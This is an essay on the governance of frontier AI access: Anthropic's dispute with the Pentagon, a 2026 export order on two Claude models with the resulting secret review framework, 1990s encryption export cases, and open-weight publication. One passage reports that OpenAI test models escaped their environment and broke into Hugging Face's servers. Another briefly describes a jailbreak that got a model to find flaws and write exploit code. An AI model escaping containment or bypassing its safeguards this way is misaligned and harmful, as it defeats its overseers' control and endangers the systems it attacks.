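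Anthropic's two conditions were on the right side of this line because they covered only what the Pentagon did with Claude. The Pentagon could build autonomous weapons with another company's model, and Anthropic could not have stopped it. Anthropic would have been steering if it had demanded that the Pentagon give up such weapons altogether as a condition of using Claude. Anthropic had even less practical control than SpaceX had in Ukraine, because its limits were only written terms and it could not see whether the Pentagon followed them.

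Two episodes come closer to control over individual operations. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, Anthropic would have been judging individual operations, perhaps while they were under way. Granting exceptions case by case gives the supplier a larger role in the decision than a flat ban does. In the other episode, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the American operation in January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The executive was asking about the operation, not directing it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but a general might understandably dislike such an inquiry.

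A refusal also constrains others less when they have more substitutes. Hegseth's remark about many other vendors undercuts his charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military. The Pentagon did have a short-term problem, since it gave itself up to six months to remove Claude, and Amodei was right to offer help with the change. The third step of the argument would fail if only one company could make a model the country urgently needed. The state would then have a much stronger case for compelling that company, preferably under a law like the Defense Production Act, with payment and court review.

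The same would be true if all the leading developers adopted Anthropic's two conditions. Each could truthfully say it was only declining to take part, but together they would have imposed a ban that no legislature had passed. The more immediate danger is the reverse, that no supplier will really be free to refuse. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

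### Who took which side

Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes OpenAI, Google and others as largely quiet and looking for deals of their own. But some of their employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

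Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows unusually broad support for the company. Its backers included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, a group of Catholic moral theologians, several former civilian heads of the armed services, and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief for the government. However, many of Anthropic's supporters were defending free speech or fair procurement, and did not necessarily agree with the company about weapons.

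Congress was best placed to settle the matter because it could have legislated on both uses. Its committees received Hegseth's notices in March but, according to Lin, did not ask for the missing explanation.

The government was divided. While its lawyers called Anthropic untrustworthy, the White House was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. News reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. According to RUSI, Trump said after the G7 summit in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but the designation remained.

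### Whether Anthropic applies the same standard abroad

Anthropic refuses customers in China, Russia and elsewhere at its own discretion, but it went to court when its own government rejected it as a supplier. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business and even to challenge the government.

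The charge of inconsistency fails in its simplest form. Anthropic objected to a label that drove other customers away and to punishment for speech. It did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business, just as it does not accept that foreigners have a right to Claude. A government also has to follow the constitution that gives it its powers, while a private seller has no equivalent duty to hear a customer before refusing to sell. Anthropic does not reject all state control either, since it complied with the export order of June 2026.

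Anthropic and the Pentagon had similar reasons for their exclusions. Anthropic excludes Chinese-owned firms because of what Chinese law could make them do, and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company could change Claude's behaviour, however good its intentions. Both acted on what others might do, without evidence that they had done it. Anthropic told the courts that such a rule is unfair without notice, evidence and a hearing, but it offers none of these to the software developer in Poland who loses Claude because her employer is Belarusian.

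Anthropic has also defended its ownership rule by appealing to the strategic interests of the United States and its allies. Elected governments are responsible for deciding what those interests are. The company can consistently refuse to help anyone do certain things, and it needs no mandate to do so. It has more trouble claiming to act for the alliance abroad while denying that the alliance's largest government may define those interests.

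The surveillance condition protected only Americans. If mass surveillance is wrong in itself, it is as wrong in Kenya as in the United States. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a government's power over its own voters is a special danger to democracy, but a Kenyan may still wonder why the condition didn't cover people in other countries.

### The five questions for both sides

Voters and Congress authorised the Pentagon to choose its suppliers and to exclude risky ones, but nobody authorised the boycott that Hegseth announced. Anthropic needed no authorisation to decline work. The Pentagon had authorised Anthropic's limits on how the military used Claude by agreeing to them, though it later withdrew that agreement.

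Anthropic applied two written conditions that its customer had known about for two years. The Pentagon's criteria are in public statutes, but if the appeals ruling stands, a contractor can hardly tell which licence terms might lead the Pentagon to treat it as a security risk.

Amodei explained the company's reasons in private emails and in public. The government's reasons changed as the case went on. It first cited a switch that did not exist, then hidden flaws in later versions, and finally a general lack of trust.

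Anthropic had a better way to appeal than anyone turned away in the earlier cases. Two independent courts examined the government's decision, and one overturned part of it. The process was slow and came after the damage had begun, but Singapore's government had no similar way to appeal against Anthropic, nor did Ukraine's against SpaceX.

The Pentagon answers to Congress and, through the president, to American voters, while Anthropic answers to its investors and customers, and to the courts if it breaks a contract. Foreigners whom an autonomous weapon might one day target cannot hold either accountable.

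## The June 2026 export order: a government takes over the decision

The Pentagon fought Anthropic over how the military could use Claude. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department decided who could use Anthropic's two newest models, which affected customers everywhere. Critics of Glasswing had complained that an unelected company was choosing who got a dangerous model. In June an elected government chose, so the case helps separate complaints about who decides from complaints about how the decision is made.

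### A voluntary review

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot give them powers that Congress has not granted. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to design a "voluntary framework" for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers that took part in the framework would give the government a covered model up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company got it, and would work with officials "to select trusted partners" for early access. In April Anthropic had selected its early-access partners itself.

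Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, worried instead that the order rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed the ordinary ways of making rules and holding officials to account.

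### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic had shown the government the model before release, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence before it gave either model to any foreign person, "wherever located", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited his legal powers but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Fortune (2026) reported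 that the restriction applied even to foreigners in the United States and to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the researchers used a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

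The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. In the company's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

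If those tests are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic was judging a fault in its own product days after the launch, while preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a good reason for someone else to judge. Lutnick's department had suitable people at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick has not publicly explained what part, if any, CAISI's researchers played in the decision of 12 June.

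Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly relented, though Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter in which he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it again too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described those on the list only as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

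On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. It had planned to release the model to everyone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and attributed it to a government request. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which cites Axios.

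Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and the company restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for testing them. Anthropic presents these commitments partly as a continuation of earlier work, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much of this it agreed to because of the shutdown.

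### A framework that few people have read

In July CNBC reported that government officials were choosing who would get new models. The framework Trump had ordered might have shown how they chose. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The official accepted that the document was not classified, but said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone.

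*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers saw the framework, while the White House mostly left out those who publish open-source models. Large laboratories can therefore prepare for the review, while small rivals have to guess what it involves.

On 1 September Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it requested the framework's text, the names of those taking part and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages with almost all of the text blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides then reached an agreement, but by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to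 produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether a developer that follows it may share a model with foreign governments, both questions raised in Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result "de facto licensing". Formally, OpenAI agreed to a request, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened it. But according to Sacks, the government had used its legal powers two weeks earlier, after Anthropic refused officials' request to act. OpenAI probably agreed at least partly because it expected similar treatment if it refused.

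Calling the present arrangement "licensing" makes it sound more transparent than it is. A licensing law publicly sets out what it forbids, who may grant permission and on what conditions. Developers now need something close to permission, but the public cannot look up the conditions.

### What the law allowed

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through detailed regulations. Most controls are set out in public lists, which an exporter can check before a sale.

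BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something the lists do not restrict. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to stop American firms from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. A letter takes effect at once, whereas changing a public rule usually takes months. The department often follows a letter with a public rule.

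Lutnick cited two provisions. The first lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges some factual basis for using the first, given what the models can reportedly do, but the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreigner. Many foreigners are unlikely to pass the models to those intelligence services.

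The second provision raises a procedural problem. The statute requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the Commerce Department identifies an emerging technology. In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked whether the department had met these requirements and, if not, on what basis it claimed to bypass them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

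Applying export controls to foreigners inside the United States required another legal concept, the "deemed export". If a company in Seattle shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the regulations treat this as an export to India. This makes sense because she could take what she learned back to India. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

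### Whether an answer is an export

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the model's weights probably receives such a release. But an ordinary user gets only the model's answers and never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts, for several reasons:

- In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
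- The rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.
- BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on the bureau's website in June.

Congress seems to have understood the law in the same way. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of controlled technology over the internet. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power, though legislators do sometimes pass such bills to remove doubt.

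Commerce has two reasonable replies, one of which concerns distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies train their models on its model's answers, so it cannot easily claim that answers reveal nothing about the model. The comparison with object code weakens this reply, though, because the rules for object code ignore a similarly laborious way of recovering the secret.

The other reply is that the regulations may cover the model's answers, whatever the status of the model itself. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a foreigner asks Fable for working code to guide a missile, the code it gives may therefore be controlled information. An article in Just Security makes this argument about AI outputs in general, and Rozenshtein thinks it is arguably right for code that helps an attacker.

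This second reply is better, but it makes Lutnick's authority plausible at best, because it justifies a narrower order than the one he issued. It covers dangerous answers but not harmless ones, such as spreadsheet formulas for a Belgian accountant. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the department has to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate them, which Anthropic and the department disputed. Lutnick also named the models themselves in his letter, not any category of answer.

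### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's designation but did not sue over the export order. HSF Kramer concludes from the quick settlement that cooperation may work better than litigation. This is probably sound advice for a company that loses money every day its model is unavailable and will soon need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. But if companies follow it, those best placed to challenge the government's powers may never test them in court.

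A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The American company, which makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion had a contractual right to use Fable, on which it had built its product, and argued that the order went beyond the export statute.

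Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the general law that lets courts ask whether an agency acted reasonably, so a challenger such as Legion has to claim that the department exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion also argued that a model's answers are informational materials, which a separate law on economic sanctions protects from government controls.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, while the case was pending. American courts generally won't rule on an order that no longer has any effect, although they make an exception when the government could easily do the same thing again. Legion has a fair case for that exception, since the framework gives the government a role in every major release. Still, if a department can impose an order in 90 minutes and lift it in 18 days, courts usually won't have time to review it while it is in force.

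### The argument from state authority

The case for letting the government decide is that a model capable of breaking into computers endangers people who never chose to deal with its developer. Somebody has to protect them, and an elected government is a better candidate than a company. Voters can remove it, and it acts under laws that their representatives passed. It does not depend on revenue from the model, and its intelligence agencies may know which attackers want such a tool. It can also restrain every developer in the country, while Anthropic can restrain only itself. This argument does not depend on the quality of Lutnick's letter, and it will persuade anyone who agrees with Kant that people need a common legal order to be secure in their rights.

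The argument does establish that the United States may regulate Anthropic. The company operates on US territory, under US law and with the protection of US courts, and no one else has a comparable claim to set limits on it. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the Trump administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

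An election, however, authorises a president to use only the powers of the office, and Congress decides what most of those are. Whether American voters authorised the letter of 12 June therefore depends on whether Congress, in 2018, gave the department control over questions that foreigners send to a computer in California. If it did not, Lutnick acted without the democratic authorisation that distinguishes him from a company's chief executive.

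The order also targeted people who cannot vote in American elections. Few people think it wrong for states to restrict weapons exports without consulting foreign buyers, but the foreigners in this case were already customers, and some had built their work on the model. The think tank CEPA concluded that allied governments which build their operations on American models leave themselves "at the mercy of a dependency". In Philip Pettit's terms, the foreign customers had been exposed to Anthropic's discretion and now found they were exposed to Washington's as well.

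### Fuller's requirements

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller offered a way to tell when even an authorised government has stopped ruling by law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagines a king named Rex who tries to reform his country's legal system and fails in eight ways. Rex first decides each dispute without any general rule, then writes a code but keeps it secret. Later he applies rules retroactively, writes rules nobody can understand, contradicts himself, demands the impossible and changes the rules too often. Finally, he gets his rules in order, but his decisions bear no relation to them.

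Fuller thought that a ruler who fails completely in any of these ways has made no law at all, rather than bad law. He defined law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules", and people cannot govern their conduct by rules they cannot know or follow. Law also involves a kind of bargain, in which citizens obey on the understanding that the government will apply the rules it has announced.

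The order of 12 June did worst on publicity. The department never published it, and the public learned of it from Anthropic and then from a leaked copy. The framework is worse in this respect because it is meant to last and because it affects developers who have not seen it, whereas the one company bound by the secret letter at least had a copy.

Fuller's demand for general rules allows orders that name one company, just as court judgments name people, but it requires the order to apply a rule that would also cover others in the same position. The department has given little evidence of such a rule. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the rule should also have covered OpenAI, unless there was a relevant difference that nobody has explained. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the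 order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Neither fact proves that the government singled out Anthropic from spite, but a published rule would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

The order was prospective only in that Lutnick did not punish Anthropic for what it had already sold. It gave no time to adjust, and the company had released Fable only after showing it to the government. Anthropic's customers had no warning, though the company had some if Sacks is right that officials had first asked for a repair.

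Anthropic could tell from the letter whom it had to exclude, but not what it had to fix to get the models back. Four days before the first partial exemption, the regulations did not specify how good a company's safeguards had to be. The House members asked what the criteria were for lifting the controls and who would decide.

Two of Fuller's other requirements are just as relevant. Lutnick came close to demanding the impossible, because Anthropic could obey an order about foreigners only by cutting off Americans as well. If the order had stayed in force, its ban on Anthropic's foreign employees could also have kept some of the company's researchers from repairing the fault.

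Fuller cared most about whether officials follow the rules they announce. On 2 June the president disclaimed any licensing of new models, and on 12 June his commerce secretary required a licence for two of them. A lawyer can reconcile the two, because the disclaimer covers only its own section of the president's order and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already had. But a developer who concluded from the disclaimer that it could release a model without a licence would have been wrong within two weeks.

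This test has limits. Fuller himself thought fixed rules work badly for some government tasks, such as dividing up scarce resources like airline routes. Choosing the first hundred organisations to defend with a new model may be one of those tasks, since it means weighing many considerations that change from week to week. That would excuse some flexibility in choosing trusted partners, but not secrecy about who they are or which considerations matter. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected more fundamentally that a government can meet all of Fuller's requirements and still do wrong. For example, a clear, public and general rule denying AI to the poorest countries would pass the test.

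### The defence of secrecy and speed

National security officials have reasons not to work the way Fuller recommends. If they publish the exact test they use to decide whether a model is dangerous, a developer can train its model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker can learn what the test fails to catch. Publishing the Amazon technique while it still worked would have spread it.

Speed matters for a similar reason. If a jailbreak really turns a public model into a weapon, a consultation lasting several months leaves people unprotected in the meantime. A hosted model is also unusually well suited to emergency measures, because the developer can turn it off in minutes and turn it on again later. If officials act too early, people lose a few weeks of service, but an attack on hospitals can kill patients. Because the facts were in dispute, a cautious official might reasonably have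 shut Fable down before studying the evidence. Mayer Brown describes the department as having used the tools it had, which did not rule out more exact ones later.

This is a good defence of acting on 12 June if the threat looked serious that day. It has to account for the harm to defenders as well as to ordinary users, since some organisations were already using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their systems. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a writer who supports government oversight of AI, denied that the order had made anyone safer and called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

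The defence is also strongest in the first few days. Police may arrest a suspect without asking a judge, but they must bring him before one soon afterwards, and the same arrangement would have worked here. Lutnick could have ordered a one-week suspension, then given Anthropic the evidence and let an independent reviewer hear both sides in private. Instead, the order applied "until further notice". Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government uses blunt tools because it lacks a trusted process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds.

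The government can keep a test secret without hiding everything around it. Trump's own order sensibly classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. Protect Democracy says it wants to know who takes part, on what terms and by what process, and that it does not want the benchmarks or thresholds. An attacker would gain little from learning that a hospital refused access has 30 days to complain.

Other cases suggest that more openness is possible. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on how it happened, and outside evaluators had published their own. Courts also expect reasons in security cases. Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington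 ruled partly for a drone maker that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company, because the Pentagon had given no public reasons.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not object to the government having this power. In an essay published days before the letter, Dario Amodei argued that government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if an outside assessment shows that it presents unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the controls ended, the company called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers and for a "durable, transparent process". Congress would have to pass such a law, and members have begun to introduce bills.

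This position is consistent and addresses most of the June order's faults, but it also suits Anthropic. The company spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind Trump's order, and it has the resources to meet demanding rules that a small competitor could not. The proposal could still be right, but Anthropic's self-interest is a reason to let open-source developers and others outside the large laboratories help write the rules.

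Anthropic has also been slow to adopt the transparency it wants in the government's process. It has never published a full list of Glasswing's members or said whom it turned away. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic published a general account of its commitments a few days later, but not the protocols.

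### The government's answers to the five questions

The government has a stronger claim to authorisation than Anthropic had in April, at least with respect to Americans, because voters elected the president and Congress gave the Commerce Department its powers over exports. It is uncertain whether those powers cover the use of a hosted model, and nobody has pointed to a statute that specifically authorises the review framework.

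Security teams have been able to read Anthropic's requirements for applicants to its own programme since October, but the government has published no comparable account of how it chose the organisations in Lutnick's annex. The government also explained its decision less fully than Anthropic, which gave its reasons for withholding Mythos in April, with technical evidence. Lutnick gave the company legal citations, and the public heard the government's side mainly from Sacks, who had left his post.

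A company may ask the Commerce Department to reconsider a decision by BIS. The appeal goes to an under secretary, who in this case would have been reviewing a decision by his own boss. By its terms, Trump's order creates no rights enforceable in court, so an organisation left off a list of trusted partners cannot base a claim on the order. Lawsuits remain possible, as Legion showed, but they are slow and the grounds are narrow.

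The government's main advantage is that it can be held to account. Members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation within a week, and no foreign ministry had the power to enforce such a demand on Anthropic. Congress can hold hearings, cut a budget or change the law. But Protect Democracy points out that Congress has not seen the terms of the programme it is supposed to oversee, and until it does, it can do little with these powers. Legion's employees in Canada had no representative in Congress to ask questions for them, and had to rely on their American employer to sue.

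## Encryption software and open-weight models: licensing against the right to publish

Anthropic could obey the order of 12 June because it ran its models on computers it controlled. If it had published the weights, it could not have taken them back, whatever the Commerce Department ordered. The United States government faced the same difficulty in the 1990s with encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it.

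### Software on the munitions list

Until the end of 1996, strong encryption was on the US Munitions List along with tanks and missiles, because foreign armies could use it to keep American intelligence agencies from reading their messages. Its strength depended largely on the length of the key, a number that an eavesdropper can try to guess. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The government readily approved many products for export with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. There are some 300 trillion trillion times as many 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher found the 40-bit key to a test message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, so foreign customers had good reason to want stronger encryption.

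An American who wanted to export strong encryption had to go through several steps:

1. Ask the State Department whether the product was on the munitions list. The National Security Agency advised on the answer.
2. If it was, register with the department as an arms exporter and pay a fee.
3. Apply for a licence, naming the recipient and the intended use.
4. After a refusal, appeal within the department. The Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the list.

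A company selling equipment to a bank in Frankfurt could meet this requirement, but someone who wanted to post a program on the internet could not, because nobody can name the recipients of a public file in advance. The government treated posting a program as an export because foreigners could download it.

The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department allowed Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* to leave the country but refused a licence for a disk containing programs printed in the book. A scanner can copy printed code without days of typing, which largely undermines the argument officials could make that only the disk was ready to use.

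### Zimmermann, Bernstein and Junger

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let people encrypt email with 128-bit keys on ordinary computers. He gave it away in 1991, a friend posted it online, and copies soon turned up abroad. In 1993 federal investigators began examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, a crime that carried up to ten years in prison. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. By then MIT Press had published PGP's human-readable source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe lawfully rebuilt a later version of the program by scanning thousands of pages of its printed source code.

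In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The department told him that he needed a licence. He appealed in 1993 and still had no answer when he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996) that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The same month, the government moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department. Patel ruled against the new rules too in August 1997, but she suspended her order during the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

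In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by 2–1. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, that they had no firm deadline, and that refused applicants could not get a prompt court hearing. The dissenting judge replied that source code is mostly a tool for operating computers. One judge in the majority saw merit in this view and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case, according to Internet Library, a collection of internet law decisions.

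Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it is not precedent, although people still cite it as if it were. The rehearing never took place because the government rewrote the rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could print them in a textbook but needed a licence to put them online. In *Junger v. Daley* (April 2000), the federal appeals court for his region held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They also held that the government may regulate what code does if it can show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. They sent the case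 back without deciding whether the old rules passed this test.

### What changed the policy

The Clinton administration announced a new policy on 16 September 1999 and put it into effect in January 2000. Companies could now sell strong encryption to customers in most countries after a single technical review. People posting free source code only had to email the government a copy or its web address.

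No court had forced the change. Patel's order was suspended, the Ninth Circuit was still deciding whether to rehear Bernstein's case, and the ruling in Junger's case came three months after the new rules. The risk of a defeat in the Supreme Court probably influenced officials, but commercial pressure mattered more. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and American companies complained of lost sales. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. A majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

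PGP had been available abroad for most of the decade without ending the controls, so the software's spread was not enough by itself to change them. Foreign products mattered once they began to take customers from American firms. Commerce therefore best explains the timing of the change. The lawsuits probably best explain the special treatment of free source code, since that code earned large software companies little at the time.

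### Publication as a way out

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who gets the model, a choice Anthropic made in Project Glasswing. It does not have to rank countries or judge whether a ministry is trustworthy, but it also cannot withdraw access later. Someone who thinks no company has the right to choose the recipients may conclude that publication is the most legitimate course, because it excludes nobody.

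Philip Pettit's account of domination best supports this argument. Ukraine depended on Musk's goodwill because he could cut off Starlink, but nobody can cut off a model that an army runs on its own computers. Just Security adds that most governments, universities and small companies will never be able to build a frontier model, but they can adapt an open one to their own languages and laws.

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone permission to use them, but not the hardware to run them. The largest open models have more than two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, these would take up about two terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A university in Malawi would probably have to rent computers, but it could choose among competing hosts instead of depending on the developer, which is a substantial gain.

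### One decision for everyone

Publication also exposes people to a risk they did not choose. A hospital's patients, for example, have no say in whether a developer publishes a model that can break into the hospital's network. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, credit open models with enabling research and wider access, but warn that existing rules are inadequate for the risks of models that cannot be withdrawn once released.

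The danger grows with the number of developers able to publish. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its own safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Four cautious developers cannot undo the fifth's decision to publish, so the most optimistic developer in effect decides for all of them. Real developers' judgements are not independent, since they read the same research and test for similar dangers, but the risk still grows with the number of developers.

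Defenders of open release can answer that the same software helps hospitals find their own flaws. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that equal access is still a bad outcome, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. Glasswing's record supports his claim about the pace of repairs. The comparison with encryption also fails here, because encrypting your email protects it even if criminals have the same program, whereas a tool that finds flaws protects you only if you find and repair them before someone else uses them.

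A developer could give defenders the model first and publish it some months later. But somebody would have to pick the defenders, so the complaints about Glasswing would apply again, though for a shorter time. The delay would also need an end date that the developer cannot keep postponing.

A release should be judged by the risk it adds to what attackers can already do. If several equally capable models are already public, publishing another changes little, and refusing to publish it mainly protects the developer's sales. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for the most advanced models and weak for models a year behind them.

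American companies fought over this in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes an open letter that Nvidia organised against such limits. OpenAI and Google signed it days after it came out, but Anthropic did not. Each side argued for what suited its business, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Tech Policy Press took a position between them, arguing that a ban would be a terrible idea but that this does not mean open models should escape the duties to reduce risk that apply to closed ones.

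### Whether weights are speech

A government that required a license to publish model weights would face Bernstein's argument again. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks the comparison fails because people write source code partly for other people to read, while weights serve mainly as instructions for machines. Even a model's developer could learn almost nothing from reading a page of its weights, which would be a page of decimals. The fact that researchers study weights to learn how models work does not make weights speech, just as studying rats does not make rats speech.

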